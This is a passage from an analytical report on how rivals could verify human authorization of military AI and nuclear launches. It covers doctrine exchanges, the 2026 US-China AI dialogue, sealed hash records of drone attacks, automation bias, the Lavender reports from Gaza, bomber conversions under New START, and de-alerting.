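Senior officers from the same 35 states spent three weeks in Vienna in January and February 1990 explaining their doctrines to one another. Colin Powell, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Moiseyev, took part. The participants discussed how doctrine related to the structure of their forces, their training and their budgets, where a false account would be most likely to show.

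Budgets were a poor check on the Soviet account. In 1989 the Soviet government announced defense spending of 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the figure it used to publish. American intelligence estimates were still considerably higher. Soviet planners set prices by decree, so foreigners could not have worked out how much the military consumed even from an honest ruble total. Withdrawals of troops and tanks from East Germany were better evidence because they could be judged without relying on official prices.

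The seminar came two months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, when the Warsaw Pact was already disintegrating. It probably helped officers interpret the changes under way, but it did little to cause them.

The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have made less progress. A working group led by China produced a shared glossary of 227 nuclear terms in 2015, and in 2019 the five agreed to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another. Common definitions help officers avoid misunderstandings, and the pledges of human control still lack them. But a glossary doesn't describe a country's forces, so a rival can't compare it with that country's exercises or budget.

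In January 2022 the leaders of the five states jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and warned other countries not to interfere, reminding them of its nuclear arsenal.

### When states withhold the information

Russia and the United States came close to a much more direct exchange. Their presidents agreed in 1998 to share data on missile launches, and in June 2000 they signed an agreement for a joint center in Moscow. Officers from both countries would have sat together and seen data from both warning systems, so an officer who doubted a warning could have asked a counterpart about it. A temporary version had worked in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that the date change would cause computer failures. The Moscow center never opened. The two governments argued over taxes and legal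 liability, and then relations worsened.

The exercise rules had loopholes. A state does not have to give 42 days' notice of a snap exercise, one that begins without warning to its own troops. On 26 February 2014, the day before armed men seized Crimea's parliament, Russia began a snap exercise that it said involved 150,000 troops.

A state can also avoid having to invite observers by keeping an exercise below the troop threshold or by dividing it into smaller ones. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Some Western governments suspected that the actual number was much larger. Three exercises of 12,000 troops, each under a separate command, would put 36,000 troops in the field without triggering the requirement.

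Ukraine used the rule on unusual activity on 11 February 2022 to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia didn't answer within 48 hours. Ukraine then called a meeting of the participating states, and Russia stayed away. On 15 February Russia's defense ministry announced that some units were returning to their bases. An American official said the next day that Russia had instead added as many as 7,000 troops. Russia invaded on 24 February.

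Comparing Russia's account with what its forces were doing worked well. If troops had been going home, as Russia claimed, trains would have been carrying them away, but outsiders could see that the force was growing. Russia's silence was also informative, since a state running an ordinary exercise could easily have answered Ukraine's question. But the exposure came too late for other states to build up Ukraine's defenses, and Russia was evidently willing to accept the damage to its reputation.

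### Whether the measures changed behavior

The effects of confidence-building are hard to measure because states usually agree to it when their relations are already improving. A later fall in tension could come from the agreement or from whatever led them to sign it. Desjardins (1996), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, warned that supporters were overselling the process.

Some of the better evidence on confidence-building comes from a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on how their warships and aircraft should behave near one another. Their navies met every year to discuss violations. Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, found that serious incidents became less frequent. Détente may account for part of the decline, but the agreement lasted through the tense early 1980s, and both navies wanted to avoid collisions regardless of relations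 between their governments.

How doctrine exchanges affect governments' beliefs about their rivals is harder to establish, because governments keep those assessments secret. Yarhi-Milo's cases give some reason to expect that an exchange would influence intelligence analysts and leaders differently. Analysts could add a visiting general's answers to what they already knew about the rival's forces, while leaders might mainly remember their personal impression of the general.

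### Proposals for military AI

Horowitz and Scharre (2021) adapted many of these measures in *AI and International Stability*. They suggested that militaries explain how they test AI systems, mark autonomous vehicles so that others can recognize them, and keep such vehicles out of agreed areas. They also proposed strict human control over nuclear launches and an agreement on autonomous incidents modeled on the 1972 naval agreement.

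Some of these would be much easier to check than others. A ship's crew could see an uncrewed boat enter a forbidden area or cut across their ship's bow without knowing whether a person was steering it, but they could not see how thoroughly its owner had tested the software. An incidents agreement therefore avoids part of the difficulty with automation limits by setting rules for how a vehicle moves, regardless of who or what controls it.

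The 2023 American-led declaration on military AI mostly concerns states' internal practices. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for testing against well-defined purposes, and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. It provides for no inspections, and the states most worried about one another cannot use it to compare their practices.

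### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons came that November, but the two governments did not hold a second round of AI talks.

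The United States and China began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the talks and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua reported that the next round would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026), while the White House said "by November" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

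The governments announced the channel without specifying which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to handle the reports. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without authorization.

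Such a channel could help a government explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack, but it would reveal much less about human authorization. Like Russia's announcement that its troops were going home, a message that an AI system has malfunctioned is useful only if the sender is honest. Triolo added that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, a concern that has also limited inspections.

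On 10 November Bessent described an agenda closer to a doctrine exchange. He said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

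This goes beyond the Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less definite. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", and does not mention military operations. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for safeguards without defining them, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each attack. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans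 in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November and reported that both sides had confirmed it. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the round only as set for November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that was not a working session of the dialogue. An exchange on nuclear launches would also need officers from both militaries, because a treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade cannot explain how a warning center handles a false alarm.

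### Questions about human authorization

If such officers meet, one side might claim that its missiles launch only after officers have assessed the warning and the leader has given an order. The other side could then ask about staffing, exercises and what happens when something fails.

| Question | What the rival could compare with the answer | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| How many officers assess warnings, and how do they train? | Course sizes, job notices, accounts from former officers | Software may be able to bypass them |
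| How long do they take to assess a simulated attack? | Timing of radio traffic during an announced exercise | A timer may have produced the delay |
| How often do they practice rejecting a false warning? | Exercises that end without a simulated launch order | Wartime settings may be different |
| What happened during a past equipment failure? | The rival's own records of the same failure | Procedures may have changed since |
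| What happens if the center loses contact with the leader? | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

A rival can check the staffing answer with simple arithmetic. Suppose the center claims to have six officers on duty in each of three daily shifts, or 126 officer-shifts a week. If each officer averages 4.2 shifts a week after leave and training, the center needs 30 officers. If they serve for three years, it needs ten new ones a year. A rival who learns that the training course produces only three graduates a year has good reason to question whether officers are really assessing the warnings.

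A question about a past failure works best when the rival asking it already knows the answer. If the rival's satellites or listening posts recorded a communications outage on a given day, it can ask what the crews did and check whether the reply fits its records. It may be reluctant to challenge a false reply, because doing so could reveal how it collected the evidence.

The last question matters most for a system like Perimeter, but a military would probably refuse to answer it for the same reason it would refuse to admit an inspector.

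Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humans control every launch, a 20 percent chance that the officers are a sham, and a 30 percent chance that the officers are real but the computer also has a hidden automatic mode. A state with real officers would pass all the available checks 90 percent of the time, and a state with sham officers would pass them 10 percent of the time.

| Possibility | Before the exchange | Chance of passing | After passing |
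|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control every launch | 50% | 90% | 61% |
| The officers are a sham | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Real officers, hidden automatic mode | 30% | 90% | 36% |

The exchange nearly rules out the sham, but the estimated chance of a hidden mode rises from 30 to 36 percent. A state with real officers and a hidden mode passes these checks as easily as an honest one.

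## Checking after an attack that a human authorized it

A hidden automatic mode may leave no evidence until somebody uses it. Like Lin, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) doubted that inspectors could rule out such a mode by examining software in advance. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, they proposed after-the-fact verification instead, in which a military keeps tamper-proof evidence of each attack and outsiders later check whether a human ordered it.

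The scheme is meant for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow armed drones and other remotely operated weapons. Every attack would need a human in the loop, with narrow exceptions for defenses against incoming missiles and shells. Altmann, a physicist, set out the idea again in a Lawfare article, *Verification Is Possible* (2024), noting that verification had so far played little part in the debate over banning autonomous weapons.

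### Recording and sealing an attack

Under the scheme, the operator's console for a remote weapon records the video and data on its screen, the operator's commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest storing these codes in physical keys that both people must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work. The weapon keeps its own record, including the moment it fires.

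The state keeps all these recordings, so a treaty organization needs a way to know that nobody has altered them. It can use a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same code, changing even one bit gives a different code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the file. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Every SHA-256 code is 64 characters long, even for an hour of video.

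The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator selects a target and orders the attack, and the console saves its recording.
2. A device at the console stores the hash of the recording and the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public, and they call the stored pair a "use of force identifier".
3. The weapon fires. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects this and stores the time with a hash of the weapon's own data.
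4. The console sends its identifier to the weapon's glass box, which stores a copy.
5. Inspectors from the treaty organization visit periodically, collect the codes from both boxes and check that the boxes are working and properly installed.
6. Months later, the organization asks for the original recordings of particular attacks. It computes their hashes and compares them with the codes it already holds.

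The time stamps show whether the order could have caused the attack. If the console recorded an order at 14:03:07, a weapon that fired at 14:03:09 could have been acting on it, but one that fired at 14:03:05 could not. The two clocks must agree closely, because a three-second error could reverse the sequence. The copy of the identifier in the weapon's box shows that the weapon and the console were in contact. Without it, a state could claim that an order from any of its consoles had caused the attack.

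Many drones destroy themselves when they attack, along with any box they carry. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. All the evidence would then come from equipment in one place, which would make it easier to fake. He accepts that the rules for these weapons still have to be worked out.

Altmann expects the scheme to cost little, since armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. He also argues that anyone who stole the organization's database would learn nothing useful. This is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would reveal how many attacks each console had ordered and when. Collecting the codes some weeks after the fighting would reduce that danger.

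A matching hash proves that a recording has not changed since the box sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine. A state could let a computer issue the order and seal it together with old video of an operator's hands. This would take some effort, because the state would have to prepare the fake within seconds and the video on the operator's screen would have to match what the weapon's camera recorded. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person.

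### Sampling a campaign

Altmann would have the organization choose which attacks to check at random, or in response to a challenge when something looked suspicious. The formula used earlier for missile inspections also gives the chance that a random sample of recordings will include a violation. The table applies it to a campaign of 10,000 drone attacks.

| Attacks that no human authorized | Chance of detection with 100 recordings | Chance of detection with 300 recordings |
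|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 10% | 26% |
| 100 (1%) | 64% | 95% |
| 500 (5%) | 99% | More than 99% |

An organization that examined 3 percent of a state's recordings would therefore probably catch the state if it let computers authorize one attack in 100. These figures assume that investigators recognize every false recording they see. If they recognize only half, a 95 percent chance of detection falls to 78 percent.

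Lost recordings also make checking harder. Shells destroy consoles and disks fail, so an honest state might lose 2 percent of its recordings, or about six in a sample of 300. A dishonest state could delete the recordings of its 100 unauthorized attacks and expect only three more to be missing from the sample, and investigators could not easily tell deletion from accidental loss. A treaty would need to limit how many recordings a state could lose, or require it to keep copies in separate places.

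### Evidence from the battlefield

The Gubrud–Altmann scheme depends on the accused state's cooperation. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, looks for evidence that an opponent or an independent investigator could collect without that cooperation. He argues that verification has focused too much on what states produce and acquire. That focus suits nuclear weapons, which need special materials, but even hobbyists can automate aiming and firing, as they have with paintball turrets.

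One sign is reaction speed. A remote operator has to receive the picture, understand it and send a command back. If a vehicle comes out from behind a building and a drone changes course to hit it a tenth of a second later, no remote operator can have made that decision. A slower reaction would give investigators much less evidence, because a programmer can add a delay.

A large swarm that adapts to events is also probably making some decisions by itself, since people are unlikely to be able to coordinate hundreds of drones at once. Altmann gives a similar warning sign, which is that a swarm splits into more independent groups than the attacker could plausibly have operators for. But a large number of drones alone is weak evidence, since each may be following a route that someone programmed before takeoff.

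Investigators can also examine crashed drones, whose flight logs, images and components can show how they worked. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and many come down in enemy territory.

| What investigators find | What it suggests | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| No means of receiving commands | The drone operated by itself after launch | A person may have chosen the target before launch |
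| A chip designed for AI | The drone could process images on board | The chip may only help it steer toward a target that a person selected |
| No such chip | The drone probably could not choose targets | Simple automatic weapons need little computing power |
| Encrypted or destroyed memory | Very little | Many militaries protect their equipment this way |

Investigators would need to look for more than a radio, because some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a long optical fiber that unwinds behind them.

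Kallenborn considers forensics an incomplete solution and would combine it with intercepted orders and evidence of how a military trains and organizes its drone units. His example of an unresolved case is from Libya. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers there. A senior Turkish official denied that anyone had used it that way but acknowledged that Turkey had the technology. A sealed record of the attack could have helped settle the dispute.

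### Whether there were enough operators

The argument about swarms can be made more general. Suppose a military carries out A attacks in a day and claims that a person reviewed each one for at least t hours. It has S operators, each of whom works h hours. The reviews cannot take longer than the operators' total working time, so the claim can be true only if

A × t ≤ S × h.

If 40 operators each work ten hours on a day with 6,000 drone attacks, they have 400 hours between them. If a proper review takes at least five minutes, reviewing every attack would take at least 500 hours, so the claim that operators properly reviewed them all is false. They could have properly reviewed at most 4,800 attacks, which leaves at least 1,200 that received less than five minutes of review or none.

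The calculation also works for short periods. If 300 drones attack within ten minutes and each decision takes two minutes, one operator can make five decisions, so the attacker needs 60 operators. A military with enough staff for the whole day might still have too few for those ten minutes.

An outsider can count many of the attacks but usually has to estimate the number of operators. If the first example had 80 operators, they would have 800 hours and the contradiction would disappear. A careful investigator would therefore assume the highest plausible number of operators and the shortest defensible review time. If the contradiction remains under those assumptions, it is strong evidence that humans did not review every attack.

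The staffing bound can disprove a claim of human approval but not confirm one. With 100 operators, the military in the example would have 1,000 hours available and need only 500. Its operators might still have approved each attack in 20 seconds, which would take about 33 hours in total, or let a computer approve everything.

### What an approval proves

Even a genuine recording of a person pressing a button may reveal little about who made the decision. People who work with reliable computers tend to accept the computers' output, a habit known as automation bias. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes studies in which people kept trusting automated results despite contradictory information.

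In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that alerted them when an instrument needed attention. When the computer failed to give an alert, about 59 percent of these students responded correctly, compared with 97 percent of those who had only the instruments. Many students also followed a mistaken instruction from the computer, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

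These were students with little at stake, but training does not remove the problem. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that researchers have found related difficulties even in experienced air traffic controllers. She explains that people cannot stay alert indefinitely while supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention. The more reliable the machine, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. An officer who has seen 999 correct recommendations may not look closely at the next one.

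In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Puscas, a badly designed display led the crew to believe wrongly that the airliner was descending toward the ship. The crew also trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much to challenge its identification of the target. The captain authorized the shot himself, so a Gubrud–Altmann record would have shown full compliance.

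The American Patriot air defense system made two comparable errors during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot can fire without human input (Sauer 2021, *Stepping back from the brink*), but crews can also keep the decision for themselves. On 23 March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at the battery. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

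On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the computer had reported an incoming missile and an officer ordered the launchers readied, but nobody gave an order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Sealed records would have distinguished the two cases, because only the first would have included a human command to fire. A rule that requires human authorization would count only the second as a violation, even though the pilots died for much the same reason in both. The computer misidentified an aircraft, and the crew did not correct the error in time.

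### The reports from Gaza

The war in Gaza led to a long dispute over how much human approval can mean. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch believes such a system learns from data on people the military already suspects, then searches the population for others like them. Relevant traits could include belonging to the same chat group or changing phones often.

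The report was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), officers used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was male, and the army had given them sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence.

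The Israeli military rejected this description, telling the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the military did not use AI to identify militants. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

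An Israeli military source gave more detail when responding to *NAZA*, a documentary about the war. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, the source described a sequence of intelligence work, planning, legal review, authorization by a commander and a further assessment as new information arrived. The source said the film's anonymous interviewees had typically described only the intelligence stage.

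The two accounts are partly compatible. An intelligence officer might spend 20 seconds on a name that planners and lawyers later examine for hours. But the later stages may also have been hurried, or may have relied on the first officer's check. The IDF's reply mostly describes what its rules require, which is weak evidence of what tired officers did during an intense bombing campaign. The officers' accounts are more direct, but they come from only six anonymous people. Human Rights Watch could not document when or how widely the military used these tools, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the military's systems.

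The staffing bound does not settle the dispute either, because the numbers of names and strikes are as consistent with careful review as with approvals that took seconds. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hundred officers working ten hours a day could finish the longer review in under three weeks. The same is true of strikes. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the air force hit more than 3,500 sites in the first two weeks of December 2023, or about 250 a day. If each strike needed five hours of work in total, the military would have needed about 125 people on ten-hour shifts, which a large military could provide.

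In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". An archive of sealed approvals could create the same appearance, because every recording would match its hash even if the officer had given the decision little attention.

### Evidence of judgment

A treaty could require better evidence of human authorization than a button press. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". The recording of the operator's screen would help investigators check this by showing whether the officer had live video and the original intelligence to judge from, or only a name and a score. An officer with only a name and a score could do little except trust the score.

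The length of the review is also useful, but the recording would have to start when the software first recommended the target. Gubrud and Altmann's recording starts just before the operator selects the target, so it could miss an hour of earlier study. It would also miss the work of planners and lawyers elsewhere, which matters if the Israeli military has described its process accurately. A very short review is more informative than a long one, because an officer can leave a recommendation on the screen for ten minutes without reading it.

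Investigators could learn more from how often officers refuse recommendations. If software is wrong in 10 percent of cases, about 100 of 1,000 recommendations will be mistaken. Officers who refuse only ten of those 1,000 must have approved at least 90 of the mistakes. The Israeli officers reportedly said an internal assessment put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, although nobody has independently audited that figure.

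The original scheme would not collect this evidence. The console's box creates an identifier only when an operator orders an attack, so a refusal leaves no sealed record. To capture refusals, the box would have to seal every recommendation along with the officer's response.

A state that knew investigators were counting refusals could tell its officers to reject one recommendation in ten at random. A better test would mix targets that the examiners know are false into the recommendations. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. If officers reject 45 of 50 false targets in a realistic exercise, they are probably examining what they see. They may still behave differently in a war, when they are tired and under pressure to find more targets.

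Interface design can also help. Puscas cites a British defense ministry report which suggests that operators stay more alert when an interface requires them to search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. A recording of an operator doing this would be better evidence of judgment than a recording of a single click.

### Weapons and approvals that escape the scheme

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons. A state could keep some unregistered, and their attacks would produce no codes for the organization to sample. The victims' records might reveal these attacks. If a country recorded 12,000 drone attacks and the organization held identifiers for only 10,000, the attacker would have to explain the other 2,000. The difference might be innocent, since people under fire can mistake a shell for a drone or count the same attack twice. In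 a war with several armed groups, investigators would also have to establish who had sent each drone.

Group approvals are easier to detect. If one command released 50 drones, the weapons' boxes would record 50 attacks that all referred to the same identifier from the console. The treaty would determine whether this broke the rule. Gubrud and Altmann want a human to select the target for each use of force, which would rule out approving a whole list at once. The American directive allows a human to select a specific group of targets, so the same record could be evidence of compliance under its definition.

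The scheme is also untested. Gubrud and Altmann called it a "conceptual sketch" in 2013. In 2024, Altmann wrote that engineers still needed to develop the glass boxes and test them in simulations, and that researchers had yet to study systematically how states might cheat. Governments would then have to cooperate in trials with real weapons. He thinks the main obstacle is political will, since the technology already exists. He may be right about hashing, which is in everyday use, but he has less evidence that the boxes would survive combat or that militaries would let foreign inspectors install them.

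### Why this does not work for nuclear launch

Sampling works for drones because there are many attacks. An organization that finds attacks that no human authorized among the first 10,000 can expose them before the next 10,000, and other states can then impose sanctions or change their own forces.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no launches to sample. A state could keep an automatic mode for decades without producing any record of an unauthorized attack. The first violation could also be the catastrophe that the rule was supposed to prevent. After a large nuclear war, the recordings and the treaty organization might not exist, and the threat of sanctions would not deter a government that had already lost its cities.

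Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for autonomous weapons that attack people and nonstrategic military targets, but say that issues of strategic concern may need stronger and more specific measures.

A nuclear-armed state could seal records of events that happen more often than attacks, such as exercises and false alarms. Suppose its officers assess 200 suspicious signals a year, and a rival is later allowed to examine 20 of the recordings. The rival could learn whether officers questioned the computer and how long they took. This would be better evidence than a general's description of the procedure, but it would not rule out a separate automatic mode that the state switched on only in a crisis. The recordings might also reveal what the state's warning sensors could detect.

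If a computer fired a single missile by mistake, sealed records might also help the country that owned it prove that no leader had ordered the launch. But Altmann's scheme allows months before anyone opens a recording, and the country under attack might have to decide how to respond within minutes. It would hear the claim of an accident before it could examine the evidence, and a government that had launched the missile deliberately could make the same claim.

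## Turning an operating rule into a physical difference

A sealed record of a nuclear launch would come too late to prevent it, so a rival needs evidence beforehand. Negotiators can sometimes get it by limiting or inspecting a physical condition that the launch depends on to happen quickly. If a state keeps its warheads in a depot 50 kilometers from its missiles, no change to its software will let a computer launch them within minutes of a warning. An inspector can check, without reading any code, whether a missile has a warhead. Proposals to limit AI chips, instead of what AI systems may do, rest on similar reasoning.

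The physical condition rarely matches the forbidden operation exactly. A president who orders a launch in person also needs warheads on the missiles, so storing the warheads in a depot prevents quick launches by humans as well as by computers. This kind of rule is easier to check than a promise of human authorization, but it also prevents some actions that the promise would allow.

### Aircraft that must look different

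SALT II put heavy bombers and missile launchers under one ceiling. Some Soviet planes of a bomber type worked as tankers, refueling other aircraft, and satellites could not show whether the air force would use them as bombers in a war. The treaty's text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), therefore counted every plane of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", which were features that the other side could see with its own satellites and that indicated whether the plane could do a heavy bomber's work. Removing the bomb bay would presumably have qualified, but painting a red stripe on the tail would not, because the plane could still drop bombs. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

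Existing bombers such as the B-52 had to meet a looser standard. Those not equipped for long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that were, and the difference could have nothing to do with carrying missiles. This was cheaper for the owner, but a rival had to trust it not to put the missiles on planes that looked unequipped for them.

*After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that by March 2017 the US Air Force had converted 41 B-52s to carry only conventional weapons under the treaty. According to a Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians removed the switch that enabled the nuclear codes and the box that connected it, fitted a plate to block a replacement switch, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires. These changes affected what the plane could do, but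 only an inspector on board could see them.

Observers can identify the B-52s that can still carry nuclear weapons by small triangular fins on the rear fuselage, according to Army Recognition. *Nuclear-Capable B-52H Stratofortress Bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) uses open sources to distinguish these planes from the B-52s that can no longer carry nuclear weapons. The fins play no part in delivering a weapon, so they show a plane's declared role but don't restrict the plane to it.

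In February 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions had made the bombers incapable of nuclear missions. It made the same complaint about 56 launch tubes on Trident submarines. The United States held that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking while it was in force. This answer became much weaker after inspections stopped in 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* records that the complaint was still among Russia's stated concerns when it suspended the treaty in 2023.

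Reversibility mattered because the 97 converted tubes and bombers did not count toward New START's combined limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve for a sudden build-up. If the United States could restore the converted tubes and bombers quickly, it had the kind of reserve that the limit was supposed to prevent.

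Restoring the bombers would be cheap. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reported the Air Force's estimate, which comes to about $150,000 for each of the 30 converted planes still in the active fleet. An official in the B-52 program called the work "relatively easy". In December 2024 Congress authorized the Air Force to begin once New START lapsed and to finish by the end of 2029. *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* (Dir.bg) reported that after the treaty expired, the command responsible for the bombers said it was ready to restore them all, but the government had made no official decision.

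Reversing the conversions would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. At 20 cruise missiles each, they could carry 1,520, but Scappatura and Tanter estimate that only about 500 missiles are assigned to them. The supply of missiles therefore limited American forces more than the conversions did. The United States also gave up little by converting the planes, since it kept them for conventional missions.

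A similar rule against automatic launch would depend on a part that a computer needs and a human crew does not, such as an electronic relay wired across a hand-operated switch. Inspectors could look for the relay, but it would be much easier to hide than a bomb bay.

### Delays built into the hardware

De-alerting means increasing the time needed to prepare a weapon for launch. In 1997 the United States and Russia could still launch thousands of warheads within minutes of an order. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) proposed making such a fast launch physically impossible for most of those warheads. They wanted to prevent mistaken and unauthorized launches, but the delays would apply equally to a launch ordered by a computer.

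The simplest step was to pin open the switches that let a missile's engines ignite. Maintenance crews would then have to enter every silo and remove the pins by hand before anyone could launch the missiles remotely. Removing the warheads would take weeks to reverse. Russian experts said the country lacked storage for so many warheads, so Blair and his co-authors also described ways to leave them in the silos. Russia could disable the device that opens the heavy lid, remove the battery that powers a missile's guidance in flight, or replace the pointed nose cone with a flat cover that would shelter the warheads but keep the missile from flying.

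In the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, Bailey and Barish (1998) doubted that any of this could be verified with confidence. The table compares the two assessments.

| Measure | Time needed to undo it | Check proposed in 1997 | Bailey and Barish's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin open the ignition switches | Hours, according to Bailey and Barish | Inspections under START | A hidden backup circuit could bypass the pins |
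| Remove and store warheads | Weeks | Satellites watch the removal and inspectors examine the missiles | The owner could have spare warheads that it never declared |
| Disable the silo lids | As long as it takes to bring in a large crane | Inspections under START | Explosives could clear the lids |
| Keep submarines at sea on low alert | 18 to 24 hours | None without elaborate new arrangements | Nobody could verify it |

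Inspectors who came only a few times a year could easily miss a pin that crews had removed the day before. Blair and colleagues therefore suggested electronic seals, which would show whether someone had put a removed part back and could report over an encrypted satellite link. A seal would cut detection time from months to minutes. It would not reveal a backup circuit, because it monitors only the part it is attached to.

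President Bush set a precedent for acting quickly in September 1991, when he took American bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for elimination off alert in only a few days. A week later Gorbachev ordered more than 500 land-based missiles deactivated. Neither country extended the practice to most of the missiles it meant to keep. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), each still had many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes.

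De-alerting would prevent a state from launching its silo missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them, even if its president had confirmed the attack and wanted to respond. Bailey and Barish considered this unacceptable, while Blair and his co-authors thought it was the main benefit, because leaders would have to wait out any alarm.

### How long the delay should be

A rival wants the delay to be long enough to detect a change and respond. The owner wants it to be short enough to prepare its weapons once it has warning of an attack. If the weapons would not survive the attack, both can be satisfied only when

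detection time + response time < reversal time < warning time.

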